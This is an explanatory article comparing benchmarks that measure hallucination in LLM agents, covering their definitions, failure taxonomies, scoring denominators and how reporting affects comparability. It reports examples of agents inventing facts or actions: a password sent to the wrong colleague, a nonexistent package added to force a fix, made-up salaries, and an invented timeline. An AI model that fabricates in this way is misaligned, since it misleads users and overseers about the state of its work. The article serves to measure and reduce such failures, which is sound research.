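# Shared benchmarks for hallucination in LLM agents: repeatable runs, coverage of failures and automated judging

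## What it means for an agent to hallucinate

"Hallucination" usually means output from a large language model that reads well but does not match the facts or the material the model was working from. In a chatbot, the result is a false sentence. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, choosing an action such as a click, a command or a call to an outside tool, reading the result, and then choosing again. An agent that hallucinates may message the wrong person or submit a software patch that fixes nothing. Researchers count such failures using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, but they disagree about which failures qualify as hallucinations.

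### The loop, and what the agent has in view

Many agents follow the pattern of *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method in which the model, at each step, writes a short passage of reasoning about what to do next and then names an action. The software around the model (the scaffold) carries out the action and returns an observation, such as a web page in text form, the contents of a file or an error message. The reasoning alone does not change the environment or produce an observation. A run's trajectory is the full record of the reasoning, action and observation at every step.

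An agent rarely sees its whole environment. In the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) model this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for acting on incomplete information. The agent receives only a partial view of the environment's true state, so it maintains a "belief state", an estimate that it updates after each step and plans from. If a click fails and the agent does not register the failure in its belief state, it bases every later plan on a false estimate. Lin and colleagues give this as one reason why hallucination is more serious in agents than in chatbots, since an error can carry through many steps before anything visibly goes wrong.

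A tester cannot open up a language model and read off its belief state, but can read the text that went into the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, divide that text into three parts:

- Task instructions: the goal, the actions the agent may take, and any constraints.
- Interaction history: the agent's past actions and plans, and the feedback that followed them.
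- Current observations: what the environment shows at this step, such as a page, a file or a tool's output.

Apart from what the model absorbed in training, this is all the agent has to go on.

### The older split between intrinsic and extrinsic

The term is older than agents. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) starts its history of the term with machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation then made it standard to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates with vaccines. If the source text states that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic, because it contradicts the source. If the summary adds that China has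 started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention, the hallucination is extrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination may be true, but it cannot be checked against the source.

Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source, it became unclear what "extrinsic" should be measured against. Huang and colleagues (2023) widened the check to include external knowledge bases in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and Zhang and colleagues likewise describe extrinsic hallucination as content unfaithful to outside, verifiable information. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *HalluLens* that this confuses hallucination with factual error. They define extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input.

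Examples from Bang and colleagues show how the choice of definition affects what counts as a hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination. Another model receives a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars and is asked where, according to the document, they took place. It answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so the answer is an intrinsic hallucination. A third model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, which is an extrinsic hallucination. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. For two of their three extrinsic tests, Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that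 most advanced models have trained on it.

For agents the intrinsic side matters more. No training set can settle whether a particular button is on the screen right now.

### Hallucinated actions

MIRAGE-Bench extends the idea of intrinsic hallucination from sentences to actions. An action is hallucinated when it is unfaithful to at least one of the three parts of the context. An agent is unfaithful to the task instructions when it violates the stated goal, calls functions it was not given, or acts on wishes the user never expressed. It is unfaithful to the interaction history when it repeats a completed step or ignores the result of an earlier attempt. It is unfaithful to the current observations when it clicks a button that is not there or proceeds as though a page had changed when it had not.

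Zhang and colleagues take their main example from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which agents do office work and chat with simulated colleagues. The agent has to tell several users that their passwords were invalid. After finishing with Mike Chen, it should switch to Mark Johnson's chat by clicking button 57 and then typing Mark's username. Instead it combines the two steps into a single malformed click, which does nothing. The next observation still shows the conversation with Mike, but the agent carries on as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password information to Mike.

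The agent makes two mistakes here, and only the later one is a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first, a malformed click, to poor knowledge of how to operate web pages. The agent had not misread anything at that point. When it sends the message, however, it acts as if a chat window were open that is not. The message is consistent with the instructions, which call for telling Mark about his password next, and with the history, which records an attempt to reach him. But it contradicts the current observation, where Mike's name is still on the page. The confusion can also persist. If a user then replies with a new password, the agent may apply it to both accounts.

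### Where the line with ordinary mistakes runs

MIRAGE-Bench treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. An action can also be wrong because the agent doesn't know the software, plans badly (a robot that tries to walk before standing up), or has lost relevant history that no longer fits in its context window. The distinction has practical use. Zhang and colleagues argue that further training or extra outside knowledge often fails to make an agent faithful, and may make matters worse by encouraging it to trust prior knowledge over what is on the screen.

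Checking the model's input can settle some borderline cases. Suppose an agent repeats a step it has already finished. If the input still contained the record of that step, the agent was unfaithful to its history. If the record had already dropped out, the cause is lost context, and the action is wrong but not a hallucination.

A harder case comes from WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software. In one task, an agent has to sort a list of incidents by two fields, "Company eye" and "Incident state". The test's designers had produced the phrase "Company eye" at random, and the software has no such field. An agent running on GPT-4o opened the list of columns, wrote that it could see "Company" and "Incident state", and clicked "Company".

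Zhang and colleagues class this click as a hallucination, and by their own definition they seem to be right. The agent could have messaged the user or reported the task as infeasible. Instead, its reasoning moves from "Company eye" to "Company" without mentioning the mismatch, as though the requested field existed. One can still defend the click as an ordinary mistake, since the "Company" column exists, the agent read its name correctly, and a human colleague might also have taken "Company eye" for a typo. The click alone does not settle the matter, because an agent that had written "there is no such column, so I will sort by the nearest one and tell the user" would have clicked in the same place. The difference between a hallucinated action and a merely wrong one therefore often shows only in the agent's written reasoning, and a test that records only actions will miss it.

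MIRAGE-Bench itself is also inconsistent in places about what counts as a hallucination. In one example, an agent tries several times to send a presentation to a colleague through the chat program, fails, and asks the user to send the file by hand. MIRAGE-Bench lists this "premature abandonment" among the hallucinated behaviours because the agent gave up too easily. But the agent noticed and reported the failure and invented nothing, so giving up early is better treated as a plain wrong action. The benchmark's own scoring rules for this kind of situation reserve the lowest mark for an agent that misses the failure and continues regardless.

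Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations more broadly than MIRAGE-Bench does, as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that arise from overconfidence in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. Under their definition, leaving out a necessary sub-task or doing sub-tasks in the wrong order can count as a hallucination, whereas both would be bad planning under MIRAGE-Bench's definition.

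### Judging by the final answer

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead judges a trajectory by its final answer. The benchmark consists of 693 recorded trajectories, mostly on questions with a known correct answer. A trajectory τ counts as hallucinated exactly when its answer y(τ) differs from the correct answer y*. This rule applies only to runs that end in a coherent, plausible answer. Liu and colleagues discard runs that hit a turn limit or stop for lack of permission, because such failures don't mislead anyone.

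The same idea identifies where the hallucination began. A step in a trajectory with a wrong answer is hallucinated if correcting it and continuing the run from there leads to the right answer. If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts as the origin. This definition depends on a step's effect on the outcome, whereas MIRAGE-Bench's depends on an action's relation to the context.

The two definitions differ on an AgentHallu trajectory in which the agent has to identify a species of bird. The correct answer is the rockhopper penguin, but at step 8 the human user tells the agent that the bird is a king penguin, and the agent gives that as its final answer. Liu and colleagues count the trajectory as hallucinated and attribute the hallucination to step 8, because the agent took the claim on trust when it could have checked the video or a reliable source.

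The agent probably did not hallucinate by the MIRAGE-Bench definition, because its answer follows the user's statement, which was part of its context. According to an analysis of the trajectory by the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent's searches had found only generic references to penguins. If so, nothing in its context pointed to the rockhopper, and the answer was wrong but faithful to that context. One might still fault the agent for not checking, but that would be poor judgement rather than hallucination.

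In MIRAGE-Bench, an agent that believes its user can still be hallucinating. Some cases add a plausible but false diagnosis to a bug report. In one, the diagnosis blames the code for mishandling a certain type of data. The agent has already viewed code that handles this type properly, but it accepts the diagnosis and writes a redundant fix. Zhang and colleagues call this a hallucination, although the agent did what the report suggested. Unlike in the penguin case, the contrary evidence was in the agent's history.

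The definitions also disagree in the opposite case, when an agent reaches the correct answer through invented or misread steps. The AgentHallu rule passes every such run. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents working on Chinese law, gives an idea of how common these runs may be. Among trajectories with a correct answer to an objective question, on average 68% contained at least one error about the law and 37% contained at least one error of process, such as misreading a tool's output. The process errors are closer to MIRAGE-Bench's definition of hallucination, though they too include some plain faults of logic. The share of trajectories with a process error ranged from 7% to 85%, depending on the model and the scaffold.

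### What the definitions disagree about

Liu and colleagues, in their paper on a unified definition, offer a way to identify where such disputes arise. They argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference world (what is true), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world under that policy. In their opening example, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization would call that reply a hallucination, while one who works on general knowledge would not.

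MIRAGE-Bench uses the agent's context as its reference world, while AgentHallu uses the answer key. Their verdicts on the penguin case differ because the agent's context doesn't match the answer key.

Whether an agent hallucinates can also depend on what it can see. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on this framework, gives the example of an agent looking for a configuration file. The agent may answer correctly when it sees the full directory listing, invent a path when it sees only part of the listing, and invent a different path when an old log contradicts the screen. HalluWorld also tests models in small simulated grid worlds, where GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view and 25.3% of questions about causes and the effects of actions. HalluWorld counts both kinds of error as hallucinations, whereas MIRAGE-Bench would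 count much of the second kind as flawed reasoning.

The unified definition does not cover every case, however. In another MIRAGE-Bench example, an agent asks a simulated executive to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. The executive asks how long this will last. The agent has no information about this but replies that it should take one to two weeks. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a clear example of hallucination. But the agent's context doesn't show whether the estimate is true or false, and Liu and colleagues hold that a claim nobody can evaluate should not automatically count as a hallucination. The reply could still count as one if it is read as a claim to know the duration, which would be false. Otherwise, a benchmark has to state explicitly that inventing an answer is a failure even when nobody can show that the answer is wrong.

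## Why separate checks give numbers that cannot be compared

Differences in definition would matter less if researchers published hallucination counts that others could convert to their own definitions. But the first benchmarks for agents mostly did not count hallucinations. In WebArena, agents do tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, and in SWE-bench they try to fix bugs in real software. Like WorkArena and TheAgentCompany, these benchmarks measure whether the agent completes its task.

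This work reported hallucinations as anecdotes, and Zhang and colleagues collect several of them in their MIRAGE-Bench paper. On SWE-bench, an agent forced through a bug fix by adding a software package that does not exist. In WorkArena, agents invented buttons or assumed that a failed step had succeeded. In TheAgentCompany, an agent sent a password to the wrong colleague. These anecdotes show that agents hallucinate, but not how often.

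A task-success score does not solve this problem either, because it gives an agent that made something up the same zero as one that failed for another reason. When Zhang and colleagues ran agents in these environments to find hallucinations, they had to go through the trajectories by hand and discard the other failures, such as agents getting lost in the menus, running out of steps or meeting a CAPTCHA.

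Zhang and colleagues show the gap they see in a table that checks seven benchmarks against six criteria. HaluEval 2.0 and HALoGEN detect hallucinations automatically, but only in text. WebArena, TheAgentCompany and AgentBench test agents over many steps but cannot detect hallucinations automatically. EnvDistraction comes closest to combining the two, but it lacks extended interaction. Only MIRAGE-Bench meets all six criteria.

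That is unsurprising, since MIRAGE-Bench chose the criteria, and some of the entries are open to dispute. It marks TheAgentCompany as lacking realistic triggers for hallucination, although its own main example comes from TheAgentCompany. It also counts needing no environment setup as an advantage. MIRAGE-Bench meets that criterion by testing models on stored moments from earlier runs, but it acknowledges that future work should also test agents in live runs. The comparison is still broadly right that tests for hallucination and tests of agents had developed separately.

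Zhou and colleagues make a similar complaint about law. They argue that error categories for general agents miss fabricated statutes, while those for legal models miss failures of planning and tool use. They responded with a new benchmark that has its own 27 error types. The field now has hallucination rates for agents, but each is based on a different counting method.

### Four sets of rates

Published rates from four recent benchmarks range from 4% to 99%. Two of them, HalluHard and AA-Omniscience, test answers to questions rather than agents' actions, so their rates don't show how often an agent will click a missing button. The comparison includes them because people also quote their results as "hallucination rates".

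*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes the follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, and a judge model searches for those sources and reads them. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and says that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

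Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, created AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model must answer from memory, without documents or tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Benchmark | Published rates | What the model does | What the rate counts |
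|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | 26% to 44% | Chooses an agent's next action at a stored decision point | Decision points where the judge finds a clear hallucination |
| LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues | 89% to 99% | Works through a legal task with tools | Whole runs with at least one of 27 types of error |
| HalluHard, Fan and colleagues | 30% to 85% | Answers questions over three turns | Sampled claims in three subjects and whole responses in programming, averaged |
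| AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues | From 4% in late 2026 | Answers short questions from memory | Wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right |

The 26% rate for MIRAGE-Bench comes from a model that could not finish the test because some cases were too long for it. The lowest rate among complete runs is 29%.

MIRAGE-Bench examines a single action, while LexAgentHallu examines a whole run and counts it as hallucinated if it contains any error, including errors such as a wrong filing deadline that MIRAGE-Bench would not count as hallucinations. The table therefore doesn't show that legal agents hallucinate two or three times as often as office agents. Zhou and colleagues' other measures show that even the same runs can give very different figures, depending on how the errors are summarized. When GPT-5.4 worked inside LawThinker, a scaffold for legal agents, 91% of its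 runs contained some error, 46% contained a process error, and the average run contained 17% of the possible types of process error.

HalluHard mixes two units in one average. In law, research and medicine, the judge checks up to five claims from each response and reports the share that fail. In programming, a single invented package or function makes the whole response count as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed on 33% of its legal claims, but if errors fell independently among five claims per response, about 86% of responses would contain at least one error (1 − 0.67⁵). The model's overall score of 30.2%, the best in the paper, averages three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

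The same models can have very different hallucination rates on different tests. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family achieves rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without web search had a rate of 71.8%. Fan and colleagues deliberately sought niche questions for HalluHard because they considered the older tests too easy to track progress.

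### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 20. Model B gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and declines 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 75% |

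Model B hallucinates less by the first two measures and more by the third, even though the answers are the same. AA-Omniscience uses the third measure, defining its hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect, partially correct and unattempted ones.

Each measure is reasonable for a different purpose. Someone who will act on whatever the model replies should care about the share of attempted answers that are wrong, and would choose B. Someone who wants to know whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge should look at how often it declines when it lacks the answer. A does better on this third measure, declining half the time compared with a quarter for B. But although both models took the same test, these two percentages are based on different sets of questions, 40 for A and 20 for B. B's questions are probably harder on average, because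 they are the ones a stronger model couldn't answer.

The choice of measure also changes the size of the gap between models. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. GPT-5 looks about three times as bad by the benchmark's own measure, but a little over twice as bad by the share of all questions answered wrongly.

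A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience does not necessarily mean that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes accuracy and a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

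The closest an agent comes to declining is reporting that a task cannot be done. MIRAGE-Bench adds a middle category for agents that neither invent anything nor report the problem, such as one that keeps searching for a field that does not exist. These cases stay in the denominator of the hallucination rate but do not count as hallucinations, so an agent that fails to report a problem can have the same rate as one that tells the user what is wrong.

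### What two teams would have to agree on

Two results are comparable only if the teams behind them settled the following matters in the same way:

- Definition: what makes an output or an action a hallucination. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search gave faulty references for 6.4% of claims, but the content of 51.6% lacked support in the source. A team that checked only for invented references would have reported a rate about one-eighth as high.
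- Case selection: which situations go into the test. Zhou and colleagues kept objective questions only when six models had failed every attempt at them, which pushes the measured rate up.
- Denominator: whether the rate is a share of claims, responses, decisions or whole runs, and what happens to cases where the model declines or gets stuck.
- Scaffold: on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that does not measure hallucination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a more powerful one.
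- Model version and settings: on HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at high effort. Medium effort was worse than low, so nobody can safely estimate the rate at one setting from the rates at others.
- Number of runs: Jackson and colleagues run their questions once, because ten repeats with a sample of models barely changed the scores. Agents need more caution, since two runs from the same starting point can diverge after a few steps.
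- Judge and rubric: which model does the scoring, and by what written rules. SAFE, an older automatic fact-checker, reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim whose support lies deep inside a document. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its general index of AI capability in August, scores rose slightly.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed what happens when a developer leaves most of this unstated. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracked changes to the company's announcement through archived copies. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, changed it to 2% within about three hours, and had restored the original figure by the next day. The reported rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

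OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved version of the model, the scaffold and the run. That is plausible, but a few points is as large as the entire rate being measured. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document for the model did not give the number of test items. Chance alone would give a 4.2% rate a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way with 500 items, and about 0.6 points with 5,000. Without the number of items, outsiders cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is more than chance.

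Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, with both models at maximum effort. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because the AA-Omniscience rate excludes every question the model got right and its questions are hard by design, while little is known about OpenAI's test. The newer model did much better than the older one on both tests. Comparing two models on one test can therefore be informative even when the rates themselves don't apply to other tests.

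### The case against a single standard

A common test would remove many of these obstacles, but it could also entrench a poor definition. Something similar has already happened with scoring. Most question-answering benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Jackson and colleagues, following *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai and colleagues (2025), argue that this encourages developers to produce models that guess. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average and declining earns nothing. A scoring rule that nearly everyone used may therefore have made hallucination worse.

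Their own net score deducts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This is an improvement, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. That may suit a quiz, but it is a poor fit for an agent that handles passwords, where one confident mistake can do more damage than many completed tasks are worth. If every developer adopted the rule, models might learn to act when they are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

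Hallucination also has no settled definition to standardise. MIRAGE-Bench is based on faithfulness to a supplied context. Fan and colleagues doubt that this is a clean measure of hallucination, because it also depends on how well a model follows the instruction to use only that context. Adopting a single standard now would decide this dispute by convention, before anyone has the evidence to resolve it.

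Developers may also optimise for the test. Reuel and Hardy describe "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns an evaluation under different conditions to get the highest score. In 2025 Meta denied having inflated the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Companies would have the same incentive to inflate their scores on a well-known hallucination benchmark.

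So far AA-Omniscience shows little sign that developers have trained on its published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on public and private questions was 0.2 points. However, this check would miss a model that had learned to decline short factual questions in the benchmark's style. Such a model would improve on both sets without necessarily becoming more honest in a long conversation or as an agent.

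Private tests do not prevent these problems. The hallucination rate that changed twice in two days came from OpenAI's own test, which was harder for outsiders to check than a shared one would have been. The objections are better read as reasons to standardise what researchers disclose before standardising a single score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, proposes that companies state what changed in an evaluation whenever they revise a result. Publishing the raw counts of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers would let readers calculate whichever rate they need. Similarly, researchers testing agents could release the trajectories with a verdict on each, so that a team with a different definition of hallucination could rescore the same runs.

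## Deciding which kinds of failure to cover

Two teams that share a definition of hallucination and publish all their counts can still report different rates because they tested different situations. In MIRAGE-Bench, GPT-4o hallucinated at 59% of the decision points where part of the task was impossible, and at none of those where a pop-up had appeared on the page. To choose which situations to test, benchmark designers need a list of possible failures. Researchers have drawn up such lists in several ways, which suit different purposes.

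### By what sets the failure off

The division by context (whether an action contradicts the instructions, the history or the current observations) helps with diagnosis, because it identifies what the agent ignored. But a tester can apply it only after the agent has acted. To write a test, the tester needs to know beforehand what situation to put the agent in. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched failed runs on existing benchmarks for situations that repeatedly led to unfaithful actions, and grouped them into six "risk settings":

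- Out-of-scope queries: someone asks the agent a reasonable question that it has no information on. An agent asks a simulated colleague who attended a meeting, and the colleague first wants to know which department organised it. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was Engineering, which nothing in its context supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash went back to the user to ask.
- Unexpected environmental transitions: an action doesn't have the effect the agent expected. One agent could not get the chat program to work, so instead of asking colleagues for the information it needed, it decided to fill in a project plan with made-up roles and salaries.
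- Unachievable goal states: the user asks for something that the environment does not contain, such as sorting by the non-existent "Company eye" column. In a similar task, the agent had to sort a catalogue by "Heavy shoulder". It clicked an element numbered a265, with a note that it was assuming this was the right column.
- Ill-specified instructions: the instructions leave something out or mislead. A real bug report claimed that a scoring function averaged over too many labels whenever the user's selection included label 0. In fact the function ignored the selection every time. The agent believed the report and wrote a special rule for label 0.
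- Flawed interaction history: the agent's own record contains repeated or mistaken steps. While looking for an old order, an agent clicked link 1492 three times, though no such link existed, and then clicked it again.
- Pop-up distractions: an advertisement, survey or notification appears during the task. An agent shopping for a beauty product under $20 sees an offer of 15% off and a list of skincare products, and may treat the offer as part of its task.

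The same trigger, such as an impossible goal, can produce several kinds of unfaithfulness. One agent given such a goal clicked a column that wasn't there, which contradicts the page. Another was told to order six laptops with a configuration option that didn't exist, and it began placing the order without mentioning the option, which violates the instructions. Labelling each failure with both its trigger and the context it contradicts shows whether a model that does badly on impossible tasks is misreading the screen or dropping requirements.

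The six settings are not a complete list, because Zhang and colleagues left out triggers that were rare, specific to one model or hard to isolate. For example, an agent may click "339" when the button's label is "a339", perhaps because most other labels on the page are purely numeric. Other models handle this case easily, so including it would add little to a comparison between models. Leaving it out is reasonable for a general benchmark, but a company that uses the affected model would want to test for it.

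### By the stage of work

Liu and colleagues sort the 443 hallucinated trajectories in AgentHallu by the kind of step where the error began. They use five categories and 14 subcategories, counting human interaction as a single subcategory.

| Category | Subcategories, with number of trajectories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Starting from false or misleading facts (37), setting the wrong subgoals (30) | 67 |
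| Retrieval | Inaccurate search query (18), incorrect material retrieved (18), misleading summary (46) | 82 |
| Reasoning | Factual (18), scientific (37), mathematical (45), general (18) | 118 |
| Human interaction | Passing on a user's incorrect message (73) | 73 |
| Tool use | Missing call (32), wrong arguments (36), unnecessary call (23), conflicting parallel calls (12) | 103 |

Dividing failures by the stage at which they occur is useful for repairing an agent. If most errors begin with inaccurate search queries, improving the agent's arithmetic will not fix them. The division is less useful for writing tests, because nobody can predict at which stage a given agent will fail.

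Liu and colleagues built the categories from a pilot set of 140 trajectories from seven agent frameworks. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers develop categories from their data instead of starting with a theory. They gave each hallucinated behaviour a short descriptive label, then compared the labelled cases to clarify the boundaries between types. Finally, they merged related labels into broader groups and discussed the result until they agreed.

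Lin and colleagues also divide hallucinations by stage, but they worked from published research. Their survey lists five types (reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication), nine sub-types and eighteen causes. Reasoning hallucinations include misunderstanding the goal, breaking it down badly and planning a single step badly. A literature survey cannot show how often each type occurs, but it makes a good checklist. This one includes perception, memory and communication between agents, which AgentHallu has no categories for.

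### By subject matter and process together

Specialists need more than a list of process failures. A lawyer, for example, needs to know whether an agent tends to invent statutes or miss deadlines, which categories such as "retrieval" and "reasoning" don't show. Zhou and colleagues worked with legal practitioners to design LexAgentHallu's two layers, which together contain seven categories and 27 subclasses.

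The first layer has 19 subclasses of legal error in four categories:

- Authority, such as citing a statute that does not exist.
- Doctrine, such as ignoring an exception to a rule.
- Procedural law, such as giving the wrong deadline.
- Application to the facts, such as mixing up the parties.

The second layer has eight subclasses of process error in three categories: planning and reasoning, memory, and the use of tools and their output. One step can contain errors from both layers. For example, an agent that misreads a retrieved provision and therefore gives the wrong deadline has made both a process error and a legal error.

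The results suggest that the two layers measure different things. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds, the share of runs with a process error ranged from 46% to 67%, while the share with a legal error stayed at 90% or 91%. A single combined rate would have hidden the variation in process errors, since it ranged only from 91% to 92%.

The legal layer takes a lot of work to build and is hard to reuse. It covers only Chinese law, and Zhou and colleagues note that it leaves out errors typical of common-law systems, such as confusing binding with persuasive precedent. Nothing in the process layer is specific to law, so a team building a medical benchmark could probably keep it and replace the legal layer.

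### How fine the categories can be

Before AgentHallu's annotators discussed their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory was hallucinated, 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step. Agreement on whether a trajectory was hallucinated is high because the annotators mostly had to compare the agent's final answer with a known correct one. Choosing the category and the step requires a judgement about causes. Agreement on the category was 92% for tool-use tasks but only 74% for both science questions and general-assistant tasks.

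These figures may overstate how much the annotators agreed, because the annotators all started from the same attributions, which language models had suggested for them to verify. Liu and colleagues also report raw agreement, without correcting for chance.

Careful annotators could reasonably disagree about how to label the "Heavy shoulder" click. In AgentHallu's terms, it could be a planning error, because the agent assumed a column that did not exist, or a tool-use error, because it passed the wrong argument to the click command. In LexAgentHallu's process layer, it could be a tool-call error or a misread observation. Training annotators further would not remove the ambiguity unless the definitions include a rule for such cases.

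Annotators also agreed less on finer categories in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which had three annotators label each of 200 failed debates between agents. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels they shared divided by the number of different labels they used between them, was 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for the finer ones. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, judge models given the same inputs and definitions also sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure. These judges saw only the final response and the correct answer, so a full record of the run might have helped them.

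Dividing failures into fine categories can also leave too few cases in each. AgentHallu has only 12 trajectories with conflicting parallel calls. If a model found the responsible step in six of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. That range is too wide for comparing models, though the category can still provide examples.

LexAgentHallu is much larger, with 3,414 cases, but some of its subclasses may overlap. Zhou and colleagues measured how often two subclasses appear in the same run, divided by how often they would if they were independent. This ratio was 7.07 for confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up doctrinal positions, and 2.82 for wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such errors have common causes. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Deadlines and appeals matter mainly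 in questions about procedure, so errors about them would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. The judge model also scores all the procedural subclasses in a single pass, and finding one error may make it more likely to find another.

A shared benchmark should therefore publish its main results for broad categories and keep the finer ones for debugging. It should allow more than one label per case. If annotators keep confusing two subcategories, the designers should merge them, unless developers would fix the two kinds of failure differently.

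### Checking for gaps

A list of categories can look complete simply because nobody has looked for what it lacks. The following procedure makes omissions easier to see:

1. Draw a grid with triggers as rows and environments as columns, and enter the existing cases.
2. Mark every empty cell as either impossible or untested.
3. Keep an "other" class for failures that fit no category, and keep the runs themselves.
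4. Ask people to describe a sample of failures in their own words before they see the categories, then try to match their descriptions to the list.
5. Turn recurring types in "other" into new categories, relabel the old cases, and repeat until a fresh batch of trajectories yields nothing new.

This grid shows the result of applying the first step to the environments that Zhang and colleagues list for each risk setting. OSWorld is a simulated desktop computer, and τ-bench simulates conversations between an agent and a customer.

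| Risk setting | WebArena | WorkArena | TheAgentCompany | SWE-bench | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries | | | Yes | | | Yes |
| Unexpected transitions | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Unachievable goals | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Ill-specified instructions | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| Flawed history | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Pop-ups | Yes | | | | Yes | |

MIRAGE-Bench fills 14 of the 36 cells. Some of the others cannot be filled, since an agent that fixes code from a command line will not see an advertisement. Others are real gaps, since a customer in τ-bench could ask for a product that does not exist, and an edit to a file in SWE-bench could fail without the agent noticing. WebArena supplies cases for five of the six settings, so a quirk in how it presents pages could affect much of the benchmark. Out-of-scope queries occur only in tasks with simulated people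 to ask them, so a low score on them might reflect either the trigger or the office and customer-service tasks around it.

The "other" class is easy to neglect. When Zhang and colleagues selected their cases, they discarded hallucinations that didn't belong to the risk setting they were targeting. This kept each test focused on its setting, but the discarded runs would have been the best evidence of settings that the benchmark lacks. Pitre and colleagues handled such cases better by leaving poorly fitting failures uncategorized, grouping them by similarity, and having a language model check each group for a possible new category. To test the finished list, they had annotators who had not seen it describe what had gone wrong in the 200 debates. Of these errors, 98.1% matched a broad category and 93.4% matched a fine-grained one.

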